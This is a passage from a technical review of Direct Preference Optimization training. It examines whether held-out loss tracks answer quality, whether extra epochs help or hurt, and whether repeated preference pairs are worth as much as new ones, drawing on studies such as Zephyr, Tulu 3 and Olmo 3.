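A model with low ranking accuracy isn't necessarily bad. Longer texts have lower total probability, and people tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can rank a good long answer below a poor short one and still seldom write anything like the poor one. The paper doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. But the results do show that DPO's loss can fall a long way without the model learning to rank the answers people preferred above the ones they rejected.

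### Held-out pairs and the model's own answers

The same paper tracked win rate through one epoch of training Pythia 2.8B, with GPT-4 judging 500 generated answers at each checkpoint. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early on, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising slowly. The loss on test pairs was still falling then, so a developer who waited for it to rise would have trained past the best checkpoint. This is more direct evidence than the scatter plots of Rafailov and colleagues because it compares test loss with answer quality at each stage of a single run with one beta.

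A falling held-out loss shows that what the model has learned about preferences carries over to pairs it has not seen. But both answers in each of those pairs came from another source, and they may not resemble anything the model would now write.

A hypothetical prompt has only four possible answers. The reference model gives a probability of 10% to each of the two answers in a held-out pair. The other two answers appear in no pair; one is decent and has 60%, and the other is poor and has 20%. After training on other pairs, the chosen answer is at 5%, the rejected one at 0.5%, the decent one at 24.5% and the poor one at 70%. The held-out loss on this pair has fallen because the chosen answer, which started out as likely as the rejected one, is now ten times as likely. But users will now get the poor answer most of the time.

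Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that any evaluation that respects both people's preferences and how often the model produces each answer must be a form of win rate. The DPO loss on a fixed dataset fails this test because it weights answers by how often they occur in the data. Zhang and Ranganath also show that drawing fresh answers from the model throughout training would not fully connect the loss to win rate, because the loss would still measure how well the model's margins predict which answer people prefer. A model can get better at that prediction without getting better at writing preferred answers.

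In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with RLHF-style methods, which generate answers during training and optimise a form of win rate, a lower training loss tended to go with a higher win rate on test prompts. These methods were harder to optimise, though, and often did worse than the theory predicted. For DPO, by contrast, Zhang and Ranganath advise choosing checkpoints by win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest another mechanism, which works token by token. The model's score for a possible next token can be read as an estimate of how good the continuations after it will be, and the training pairs cover very few of those continuations. When beta is small, the estimate depends mostly on the continuation that looks best. If the model overrates one continuation, that error can steer the whole answer. This would explain why models trained with a low beta can fit the training pairs well and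 still write worse text, but it is an interpretation of the results that they did not test separately.

### Evidence from newer models

In the most thorough recent check, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026), Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters for one epoch on about 259,000 preference pairs. They varied the learning rate and beta, measured the final loss on 1,300 held-out pairs, and tested every model on four chat benchmarks and seven task benchmarks.

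Held-out loss predicted chat quality poorly. Pooled over all sizes, its rank correlation with chat quality was 0.18, where 1 means that lower loss always went with better answers and 0 means no relationship. The setting with the lowest loss had, on average, a chat score 62% of the way from the best to the worst.

Because the loss depends on beta, they also compared learning rates within each value of beta. The table gives the rank correlations with the average over all eleven benchmarks:

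| Qwen3 size | Lower held-out loss | Higher training reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Reward accuracy appears to be an excellent guide to answer quality for the two smallest models and useless for the larger ones. Held-out loss shows the opposite pattern at the smallest and largest sizes. These numbers rest on only a few learning rates per beta and one training run per setting, so none of them deserves much weight individually. The 0.6B row is especially doubtful because the study's two AI judges disagreed about which of the smallest models gave the better chat answers. Still, neither measure is a dependable guide, because its relationship to answer quality changes sign from one model size to another.

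Mahadik and colleagues compared the held-out losses of finished models, so their correlations don't show whether win rates peaked partway through a run. Their results confirm that one epoch can be too much at the wrong settings. For the 4B model, DPO improved on SFT by 176 points of Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, but models trained with the worst settings scored below the SFT model.

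The best learning rates also fit the idea that how far a model moves from the reference model matters more than the number of passes over the data. On the 259,000 pairs, which took about 2,000 updates, the models of 4B and above gave their best chat answers at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷. On 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which took about 470 updates, the best rate was ten times as high, at the top of the range tested. A short run may need larger steps to move far enough from the reference model, and a long run may need smaller ones to avoid moving too far. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

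Two papers start from the hump and try to get more quality from each unit of KL divergence. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) fitted the same curve to two epochs of summarisation training, with a gold reward model as the judge, and found that its reweighted version of DPO gained more quality for a given KL divergence than the other methods. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested four betas on Anthropic's dialogue data, and its variant, which adjusts the strength of the KL penalty, reached a higher peak than ordinary DPO. The location and height of the hump therefore depend on the method, so answer quality can differ at the same KL divergence.

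Held-out loss can also start rising while a model is still getting better at its task. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this for agents fine-tuned on recorded task transcripts. Held-out loss reached its minimum near update 600 in each of three runs, but two of the agents performed best at update 1,396. These runs were apparently supervised. The paper's DPO checkpoints were selected by accuracy on development tasks.

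*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested DPO with 16 settings on a benchmark of agents that handle customer requests in areas such as airlines, retail and banking. One setting improved the scores in all three areas, while another overfitted so badly that its banking score fell to 0.01. Whether the implicit reward of the chosen answers had stayed positive was more informative for deciding which checkpoint to keep than the margin or the reward accuracy.

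## Do a second and third epoch help or hurt?

Extra epochs of DPO have raised scores in some experiments and erased all the gains from training in others. Differences in learning rate and beta probably explain much of this variation, because these settings determine how much each epoch changes the model.

### Zephyr and Tulu 2

The case for three epochs began with Zephyr in 2023. Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with one to three epochs of SFT, followed by one to three epochs of DPO. The resulting models scored between 6.98 and 7.26 out of 10 on MT-Bench. One epoch of each gave 7.00, and the best model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, even though DPO had already fitted almost every training pair after its first epoch. Models with more than one epoch of SFT got worse with longer DPO. The researchers don't explain why, but SFT and DPO used different datasets, so the extra SFT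 did not give those models more exposure to the DPO pairs.

In the Zephyr paper's AlpacaEval results, the later epochs seem to have mattered more than the first. The SFT model won 85.7% of its comparisons, the model with one epoch of DPO won 86.1%, and the final model, with three epochs, won 90.6%. Each figure has a standard error of a little over 1 point. The first epoch's gain could easily be chance, but the further 4.5-point gain is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. This is the paper's strongest evidence for extra epochs. However, this version of AlpacaEval didn't correct for length, so longer answers could account for part of the gain.

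The MT-Bench gain is weaker evidence. If the difference between two models' grades on the same question has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between their averages over the benchmark's 160 grades has a standard error of about 0.16. The rise from 7.00 to 7.26 is only 1.6 times that. Tunstall and colleagues also chose the best of several combinations. Nine equally good models whose scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 would typically span about 0.3 points, as much as the whole grid. The paper's main results give the finished model 7.34, 0.08 above the best score in the grid for the same recipe, so scores varied at least somewhat by chance.

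Lambert, who worked on Zephyr, similarly wrote in *RLHF progress*, a late 2023 post in the Interconnects newsletter, that differences of this size on MT-Bench are often within the noise and that it wasn't clear to him that training longer had really changed the model. The post also describes Tulu 2 70B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that copied Zephyr's DPO settings. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5 points in the first epoch, by another 4 in the second and only marginally in the third. The team chose the three-epoch model "for mostly vibes reasons", after a single run that took several weeks.

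Both models learned from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 then judged their answers on both chat benchmarks. Lambert suggests that this could count as hard-to-measure contamination. A model that spends two more epochs fitting GPT-4's ratings will probably score higher with GPT-4, even where GPT-4 and people disagree, and neither benchmark could detect that. UltraFeedback also contained some TruthfulQA questions, so the two models' high scores on that test are suspect too. DPO made both models much worse on a multilingual question-answering test, but this loss wasn't visible in their chat scores.

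### Three epochs that undid the gain

Tulu 3, the 2024 successor to Tulu 2, compared one epoch with three and got the opposite result. It trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback and averaged scores from tests of knowledge, maths, coding, instruction following and safety, as well as AlpacaEval. Most of its DPO runs used a length-normalised loss, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens before computing the margin.

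| Version of DPO | Learning rate | Beta | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |
| Length-normalised | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
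| Ordinary | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |

The cleanest comparison is at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a beta of 5, where the listed settings differ only in the number of epochs. One epoch scored 1.6 points above the SFT model, while three epochs scored 2.3 points below it. This 3.9-point gap is probably too large to be chance. When the developers repeated SFT on their 8-billion-parameter model with five random seeds, the averages differed by at most 0.3 points. The 70-billion-parameter model varied more, by 2.6 points over three seeds, and nobody repeated the DPO runs.

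In the three-epoch runs, raising beta from 2 to 5, 10 and 15 at the same learning rate increased the average from 46.8 to 53.4, 55.2 and 55.7. The tighter constraint prevented the damage, but even a beta of 15 only brought the average back to the SFT model's.

Length normalisation changes the scale of beta, so these values can't be compared directly with Zephyr's 0.1. If both answers have 250 tokens, a beta of 5 gives the same margin as an ordinary beta of 5/250, or 0.02. A beta of 2 corresponds to 0.008 and a beta of 15 to 0.06. For answers of that length, all of the length-normalised runs restrained the model less than Zephyr's setting would have.

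The last row of the table essentially uses the Zephyr recipe, with the same dataset, learning rate, beta, batch size and number of epochs. That run scored half a point below the SFT model. So the settings that gave Zephyr its best chat scores did not improve this broader average when applied to a different starting model. But there was no one-epoch run with ordinary DPO, so the result doesn't show that the extra epochs caused the drop.

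Lowering the learning rate also rescued the three-epoch run. At a fifth of the rate, with beta still at 5, the average was 56.1 instead of 53.4. One crude way to compare such runs is to add up the learning rates of all their updates. If one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁷ counts as 1 unit, and all runs used the same kind of schedule, three epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁷ come to 0.6 units and three epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁷ come to 3. The scores then line up like this:

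| Total learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55.7 |
| 0.6 | 56.1 |
| 1 | 57.3 |
| 3 | 53.4 |

Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they plotted win rate against KL divergence in runs that never repeated a pair. Four points are too few to determine the shape of a curve, and a sum of learning rates ignores the size and direction of the gradients. Still, the pattern suggests that the third epoch may have hurt mainly by moving the model too far. The developers would have needed a run with the same number of updates on fresh pairs to separate the effect of distance from that of repetition.

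They settled on one epoch for the released models. At a batch size of 128, that meant roughly 2,100 updates for the smaller model, trained on about 271,000 pairs, and 2,600 for the larger one, trained on about 334,000. Neither is much more than the number of updates in one epoch of UltraFeedback at Zephyr's batch size of 32.

### Tasks with a narrower target

Extra epochs seem safer when the task is specific and success is easy to check. Three studies report scores for each epoch (all figures are percentages):

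| Measure | Before DPO | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a forbidden topic | 65.6 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| Predicting people's preferences about adverts | 36.5 | 46.6 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| Win rate against a DPO model, general explanations | – | 76 | 75 | 74 |
| Win rate against a DPO model, detailed explanations | – | 74 | 71 | 74 |

The first row comes from *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, in which Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to avoid a topic named in their instructions and talk about an alternative. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities might have to avoid American ones. In each pair, the rejected answer mentions the forbidden topic and the chosen answer is a rewrite that leaves it out. GPT-4 judges whether an answer mentions the topic, which is much simpler than judging which of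 two answers is better. On a sample of 200 answers, it agreed with one human annotator 98.5% of the time and with another 94.5%.

The first epoch raised the success rate by 14.6 points, and the next two together added 2.6. Castricato and colleagues suspect that their beta of 0.5, five times Zephyr's, limited the later gains. That fits the Tulu 3 results, in which a higher beta reduced the effect of three epochs. Castricato and colleagues used one epoch for their final models because they wanted the chatbots to stay useful for other conversations.

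The advertising figures come from *LLMAdBench*, in the condition where the adverts carried no label. The second epoch added 7.8 points, compared with 10.1 for the first, and two more epochs after the third made almost no difference (55.4% and 55.8%). With labelled adverts, accuracy rose from 49.5% after two epochs to 50.5% after five. The model only has to predict which version of an answer people prefer, so fitting the preferences is nearly the same as doing the task well. It therefore avoids a problem that chatbots can have, which is learning to rank other models' answers without learning to write better ones.

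*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds to every pair a written explanation of why one answer was better. Its loss trains the model to produce the explanation as well as to prefer the chosen answer. GPT-4o compared the results with a fixed DPO model on 512 test prompts. There was no detectable gain after the first epoch, given an error of up to 3 points in the win rates. The study is weaker evidence about ordinary DPO than the other two, because the explanations supply a second training signal that may stop helping at a different point in training.

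Of these studies, the one on forecasting found that training kept helping for the most epochs. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two 14-billion-parameter models write pairs of forecasts, with reasoning, for 9,427 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The forecast closer to what happened became the chosen answer. Accuracy levelled off at the fifth epoch for Phi-4 and at the fourth for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The paper does not say which questions the epoch-by-epoch accuracy covers, so these plateaus may be less reliable than the final results.

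Those final results come from 2,300 questions that resolved after the training questions. Phi-4's Brier score, the average squared error of its forecasts, fell from 0.221 to 0.200. A control model trained on the same pairs with the ranking within each pair randomised scored 0.214, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the information about which forecast had been closer. These models therefore still generalised to new events after several epochs of DPO, and the scoring used no AI judge.

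Turtel and colleagues froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights. *LLMAdBench* did the same. Adapters may make repetition less harmful by limiting how the model can change, but neither study compared them with training all the weights. Tunstall and colleagues trained all the weights and expected adapters to give similar results, but didn't test this.

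### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests of general chat training provide little evidence that a second epoch helps. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared one and two epochs for several versions of DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, with a reward model as the judge. The second epoch lowered the win rate for one version and raised it slightly for two others. The best one-epoch model won 61.3% of comparisons, and the best two-epoch model won 59.5%. These mixed results suggest that a second epoch makes little difference on average, even though it doubles the number of updates.

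*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on a large dataset of human preferences and kept the epoch with the lowest validation loss, which was generally the first. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, forty times Zephyr's, and beta was only 0.05. In one case these settings made the 70-billion-parameter model count upwards or repeat itself endlessly, and the researchers had to raise beta to 0.2. Each prompt's chosen answer was paired with three rejected ones, so the model saw it three times in the first epoch. All of this would favour stopping early. But Barla and colleagues warn that validation loss is only a loose proxy for answer quality, so the choice of the first epoch is weak evidence that a second would have made the answers worse.

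*POET* (2025) used DPO to train a model that rewrites users' prompts before an image generator sees them. Training went through about 60,000 examples in rounds of 10,000, so six rounds made one epoch. Every measure improved during the first epoch. After that, image quality, aesthetics and the average win rate fell, while the match between text and image kept improving. The paper concludes that one epoch is enough and that more data might bring further gains. The timing fits overfitting from repetition well, but no run continued past round six on new examples, so the model may instead have moved too far from its starting point.

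### What could explain the disagreement

The choice of benchmark can reverse a result. *POET* would have favoured longer training if it had measured only how well images matched their prompts. When Mahadik and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the learning rate that gave the best average on task benchmarks was five times the one that gave the best chat scores, at the same beta. The average rank correlation between two task benchmarks was 0.18, compared with 0.78 between two chat benchmarks, so an average over many tasks depends heavily on which ones it includes.

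It isn't safe to assume as a general rule that longer training raises chat-judge scores and lowers task-benchmark scores, although Zephyr and Tulu 3 together seem to suggest this. In the results from Mahadik and colleagues, chat scores were higher with the gentler setting. Those results don't refute the idea, because the runs lasted a single epoch and used a different model and dataset.

A narrow test can also miss harm from extra training. Castricato and colleagues checked their final one-epoch models on general benchmarks and found little change, but for the second and third epochs they reported only the forbidden-topic score, which would not show a loss of other abilities. Such a loss occurred in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, where one DPO setting made agents forget much of what they had known about handling airline and retail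 requests.

The number of epochs is also a poor measure of how much training a model has had. The forecasting data has 9,427 pairs, about a seventh as many as UltraFeedback. Turtel and colleagues report a batch size of 2 with 4 accumulation steps, on eight processors. If that batch size is per processor, an epoch takes about 150 updates and five epochs take about 740, well under half as many as Zephyr's first epoch. If it is the total, five epochs take about 5,900 updates, as many as Zephyr's whole run. Their learning rate was 100 times Zephyr's, but rates for adapters and for full training aren't comparable, so it is hard to say which model was trained more heavily.

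The learning-rate schedule also makes these results harder to interpret. If Zephyr's linear schedule reaches zero at the end of three epochs, the first epoch gets 51% of the run's total learning rate, the second gets 37% and the third gets 12%. Tulu 2 copied Zephyr's settings, and its gains on AlpacaEval (5 points, 4 points, then almost nothing) follow roughly the same proportions. Its third epoch may have added so little because the updates were tiny, not because the model had nothing left to learn from the pairs. Turtel and colleagues also used a linear schedule, so their plateaus may have the same cause.

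The learning-rate schedule also affects how to interpret a comparison between epochs. The learning rate, summed over all steps, is about one and a half times as high in the first epoch of that three-epoch run as in a complete one-epoch run with the same peak. The figures for Tulu 2 and *LLMAdBench* come from checkpoints saved during longer runs, so a developer can use them to judge whether continuing those runs was worthwhile. The Tulu 3 rows compare complete runs, as Zephyr's grid appears to, which helps in deciding how long a run to plan.

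None of these studies tuned the learning rate separately for each number of epochs, so a well-tuned three-epoch run might do better than the published ones. The Tulu 3 results give some support for this, since the only three-epoch run that beat the SFT model used the lower learning rate. That run still scored 1.2 points less than a single epoch at the higher rate.

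## Is another pass over old pairs worth as much as new pairs?

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding new prompts to the DPO data improved results, while making more pairs from old prompts did not. The paper does not compare a repeated pass over old pairs with training on the same number of new pairs, and neither experiment separates the effect of extra data from the effect of extra training.

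### New prompts and recombined answers

One experiment used progressively larger training sets in which every pair had its own prompt, and scores rose noticeably on several benchmarks. The other kept UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts and formed more pairs from the four answers to each, raising the total from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000. The average score with 383,000 pairs was about the same as with 64,000. Scores fell slightly on AlpacaEval, on DROP (questions that require reasoning over a passage) and on GSM8K (school maths problems).

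Four answers per prompt make six pairs, so 383,000 pairs is nearly every pair that 64,000 prompts allow. The larger set uses the same answers and ratings, but it adds some information because the usual method pairs the best answer with a random one of the other three and leaves out comparisons among those three. The added pairs are also weaker examples. If the answers rank from first to fourth, the usual method pairs the best answer with one two places lower on average. Across all six pairs the average gap is 1.67 places, and in half of them the chosen answer is not the best of the four.

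Adding new answers to old prompts can also fail to improve results. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports DPO runs on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs, with more answers sampled to make the extra pairs. On SysBench, which tests whether a chatbot obeys the constraints in its system prompt, the three models satisfied 80.6%, 80.9% and 80.3% of constraints. A model trained on 5,000 pairs built by the paper's own method satisfied 83.5%, so changing how the pairs were built helped more than quadrupling their number.

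Old prompts can still be useful with new answers and ratings. Lambert and colleagues kept the prompts from three existing datasets, including UltraFeedback, but replaced the answers and ratings with ones from their own, more recent pipeline. DPO then gave better results. New prompts don't always help. When they added pairs on unused prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to one mix for the 8-billion-parameter model, its average score fell from 62.27 to 61.55. They left all 82,783 pairs out of that model's final data but included them in the 70-billion-parameter model's.

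### Sixty-five sonnet prompts

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* used DPO to train GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. Training on 65 pairs slightly improved the SFT model, but training on 325 pairs with the same number of prompts did not. The chosen answer was always Shakespeare's own continuation, and the rejected answers were the model's attempts, one per prompt in the smaller set and five in the larger. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the narrow range of prompts, which they think the extra pairs over-reinforced.

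The number of updates is another possible explanation. At a batch size of 8, an epoch takes about 8 updates with 65 pairs and about 41 with 325. The 65-pair model did best after four epochs, or roughly 33 updates. The 325-pair model passed that number before the end of its first epoch, so it could have improved and then declined before anyone measured it.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The development set had only 12 poems, and the 0.28 chrF gain from the 65 pairs was about as large as the standard deviation across random seeds in repeated evaluations of an SFT model.

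### New pairs can overtrain a model too

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, found that more unique pairs can also lower some scores. They took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and trained for one epoch on datasets of different sizes. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more pairs either hurt or did not help. Scores on AIME 2024, a competition maths exam, were still rising at the dataset size where the other two began to drop.

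At a batch size of 128, the two peaks came after about 590 to 780 updates. Repetition can't explain the later decline, since each run used its pairs only once. So if a developer trains on 100,000 pairs, trains on them a second time and sees AlpacaEval fall, the score might have fallen just as far with 100,000 new pairs. The final Olmo 3 runs used between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs, as a compromise between tasks that peak at different points.

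Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, analyse a simple mathematical model in which this happens. A student classifier sorts points into two classes, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. Two teachers, one stronger than the other, label a fresh batch of points at every step. The student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's labels, so on average each update pushes it in the direction

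$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where θ_c is the stronger teacher and θ_r the weaker one. Part of v points towards the truth, because the stronger teacher is closer to it. The rest comes from both teachers' errors. When there are many dimensions, these errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's own, so a little of them does the student hardly any harm. With more training they build up. Geng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is a "sweet spot" in training length where the student has improved but has not yet absorbed the errors.

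Suppose the student and the stronger teacher both have a cosine of 0.6 with the true direction, the weaker teacher has 0.2, and all their errors are at right angles to each other. Even if every training pair is new, the student's accuracy starts at 70.5%, peaks at 71.7%, and then declines. It falls to 68.8% after nearly four times as many updates as it took to reach the peak, and then drifts towards 59.7%.

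This model leaves out DPO's reference model and the weight that shrinks as a margin grows, so it shouldn't be used to predict when a real run will peak. But it does show that new pairs don't remove an error found throughout their source, such as a judge's preference for padded answers, because they contain the same error.

### More data usually means more updates

Comparing published runs by their number of epochs or pairs can be very misleading:

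| Run | Distinct pairs | Pairs shown | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, three epochs | about 64,000 | about 192,000 | 32 | about 6,000 |
| Tulu 3 8B, one epoch | 271,409 | 271,409 | 128 | about 2,100 |
| Olmo 3 at its AlpacaEval peak, one epoch | 75,000–100,000 | 75,000–100,000 | 128 | about 590–780 |

Tulu 3 had over four times as many distinct pairs as Zephyr but made about a third as many updates. A better test score for Zephyr might come from its extra updates, while a better score for Tulu 3 might come from its fresh data or shorter training. The updates also aren't equivalent, because a batch of 128 gives a less noisy gradient than a batch of 32.

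Most experiments within a single paper have a similar problem. The number of updates rises whether researchers add epochs on a fixed dataset or add pairs within one epoch, so its effect is mixed with that of repetition or fresh data. Lambert and colleagues don't give the batch size or number of epochs alongside their two data-scaling results. If those were one-epoch runs at a constant batch size, the model trained on 383,000 recombined pairs made about six times as many updates as the one trained on 64,000. The extra pairs might have helped a little while the extra updates did harm, leaving the average unchanged.

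*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist misleading arguments, with increasingly large subsets of the data, one epoch each and a batch size of 8. As the subsets grew, the model's resistance to bad arguments soon levelled off, but its willingness to accept valid corrections kept falling substantially. Larger subsets also meant more updates, so we can't tell from these runs whether the additional pairs made the model stubborn or whether more training on a small subset would have made it just as stubborn.

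This also affects comparisons between datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* kept the training settings fixed for each model, with a batch size of 128 and nearly always one epoch. This is a sensible way to test datasets as developers would use them, but a dataset with twice as many pairs also gets twice as many updates, so a good score may reflect its size as well as its quality.

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) scored prompts by how much the model's preferences varied across pairs of answers. They proved that prompts with low variance can produce only small DPO gradients. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance beat training on the full dataset. If both runs lasted the same number of epochs, this may be partly because the smaller run had a tenth of the updates and so less opportunity to overtrain.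 High-variance prompts also beat randomly selected ones, which is better evidence that the choice of prompts matters.

Ettinger and colleagues also found that new pairs differ greatly in how much they help. When they generated answers with newer, stronger models and an improved judge, DPO reached an average of 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from their older dataset. They suspected that both answers in each pair were now too good. When they made sure that weak models supplied some of the answers, and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, the average rose to 57.4. How repeated pairs compare with new ones therefore depends on which new pairs are used.

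Researchers can easily avoid the confound with updates by giving every run the same number of them. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares pairs written by different models and gives every run 1,000 updates at a batch size of 128. However, it doesn't vary the number of epochs.

### When repetition wins in supervised fine-tuning

In SFT experiments that held the number of updates equal, repeating data worked much better than using new data. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions with long reasoning before the answer. They used a batch size of one, so the number of updates was examples times epochs. Each run started from the same pretrained model and had its own complete learning-rate schedule.

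Olmo3-7B trained for 128 epochs on 400 examples beat the same model trained for one epoch on 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The tests were two years of AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The averages below all come from runs of 51,200 updates:

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
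| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The researchers chose each model's learning rate using the one-epoch run, which should have favoured fresh data. The advantage of repetition has limits even in this experiment. Olmo3-7B levelled off once it had memorised its training examples almost perfectly, while the Qwen models declined after their peaks, and the smallest lost more than half its best score.

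Much of the gain seems to come from learning to finish answers, since unfinished ones count as wrong. Olmo models finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32. If those rates apply to the Olmo3-7B runs in the table, about 72% of the finished answers were correct after one epoch and about 44% after 32. The questions that a model could finish after one epoch were probably easier, so this drop doesn't mean that its reasoning got worse. It does suggest that the benchmark scores overstate how much the reasoning improved.

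Validation loss rose while benchmark accuracy improved. A DPO model's held-out loss can also be misleading. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the pretrained model already had, but they leave the cause as an open problem.

New data helped more than repetition in another supervised task. The paper with the sonnet experiment also reports training GPT-2 to recognise when two questions mean the same thing. When runs were matched by training time, a dataset of 283,000 examples beat one a tenth as large. Those runs did not have equal numbers of updates, but two of the results allow a comparison at about 4,400 updates, which at a batch size of 128 is two epochs on the large dataset or 20 on the small one. The large dataset gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86.2, against about 82.9 for the small one.

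In pretraining, a few repeats are nearly as good as new text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) measures this with an effective reuse rate:

$$E(K,N) = \frac{N_f}{N}$$

The rate is N_f/N, where N is the number of distinct examples and N_f is the number of fresh examples that would give the same validation loss in one pass as K epochs on the original N. If four epochs on 1 million examples match one pass over 3.8 million fresh examples, the rate is 3.8. In the paper's language-model experiments, the rate grew about as fast as the number of epochs up to roughly five epochs, and larger datasets could usefully be repeated more times.

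An equivalent figure for DPO would show how much another pass is worth, but it would be harder to define. Validation loss is a poor guide to the quality of a DPO model's answers, and scores that measure quality better may rise and then fall as the dataset grows. On the Olmo 3 curve for AlpacaEval, the same score can correspond to two dataset sizes, one on each side of the peak, so a repeated run with that score could be worth either number of new pairs.

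### Why preferences may behave differently from demonstrations

SFT trains a model to copy example answers, whereas DPO trains it to amplify the difference between preferred and rejected answers. In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

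Another epoch of SFT on those answers would probably bring the model closer to three headings. DPO has no such target, so another epoch of it might push the model even further past three, even though no answer in the pairs had more than that.

Mistakes in the data can also do more harm in DPO than in training on solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues found that training only on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 epochs, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 40.0% with the wrong solutions and 37.3% with the correct ones. The wrong solutions still show how to work through a problem and finish it. In DPO, a wrong label trains the model to prefer the worse answer. When Geng and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the heading experiment, the average fell to 1.1. Repetition can therefore do more harm when it leads a model to memorise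 mislabelled pairs than when it leads one to memorise wrong solutions.

A reasoning example also contains much more to learn from than a preference pair. The solutions in the SFT study could be as long as 10,000 tokens, and the model had to predict every one. A preference pair may contain hundreds of tokens, but it has only one label, and the model can often fit that label using a superficial feature such as length. Four hundred pairs contain only 400 judgements, which is very little evidence about what people want.

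Another difference is that Kopiczko and colleagues began with pretrained models that had not yet learned to answer in the required form, whereas DPO usually begins after SFT, when the model can already finish an answer. Repetition therefore could not produce the same large gain from learning that skill.

None of this proves that repetition will fail in DPO. The forecasting models of Turtel and colleagues kept improving for four or five epochs, and the cause of the SFT result is still unknown. A run of 128 epochs is also not necessarily long. With 400 pairs and a batch size of 128, it would take only 400 updates, fewer than Olmo 3 needed to reach its AlpacaEval peak.

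### The missing experiment

A limited search of papers up to December 2026 found no DPO study that varies epochs and unique pairs while holding the number of updates fixed. The closest is *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. Its method matches UltraFeedback's pairs with one another and trains on which preference is stronger, using twice as many of these comparisons as there are original pairs. In the paper's ordinary DPO runs, two epochs (7,580 updates) did not consistently improve on one. The paper's own method performed worse when the researchers built too many comparisons from the same pairs. But that method uses a different loss, and the extra comparisons contain no new answers, so the study does not compare repeating old pairs with adding new ones.

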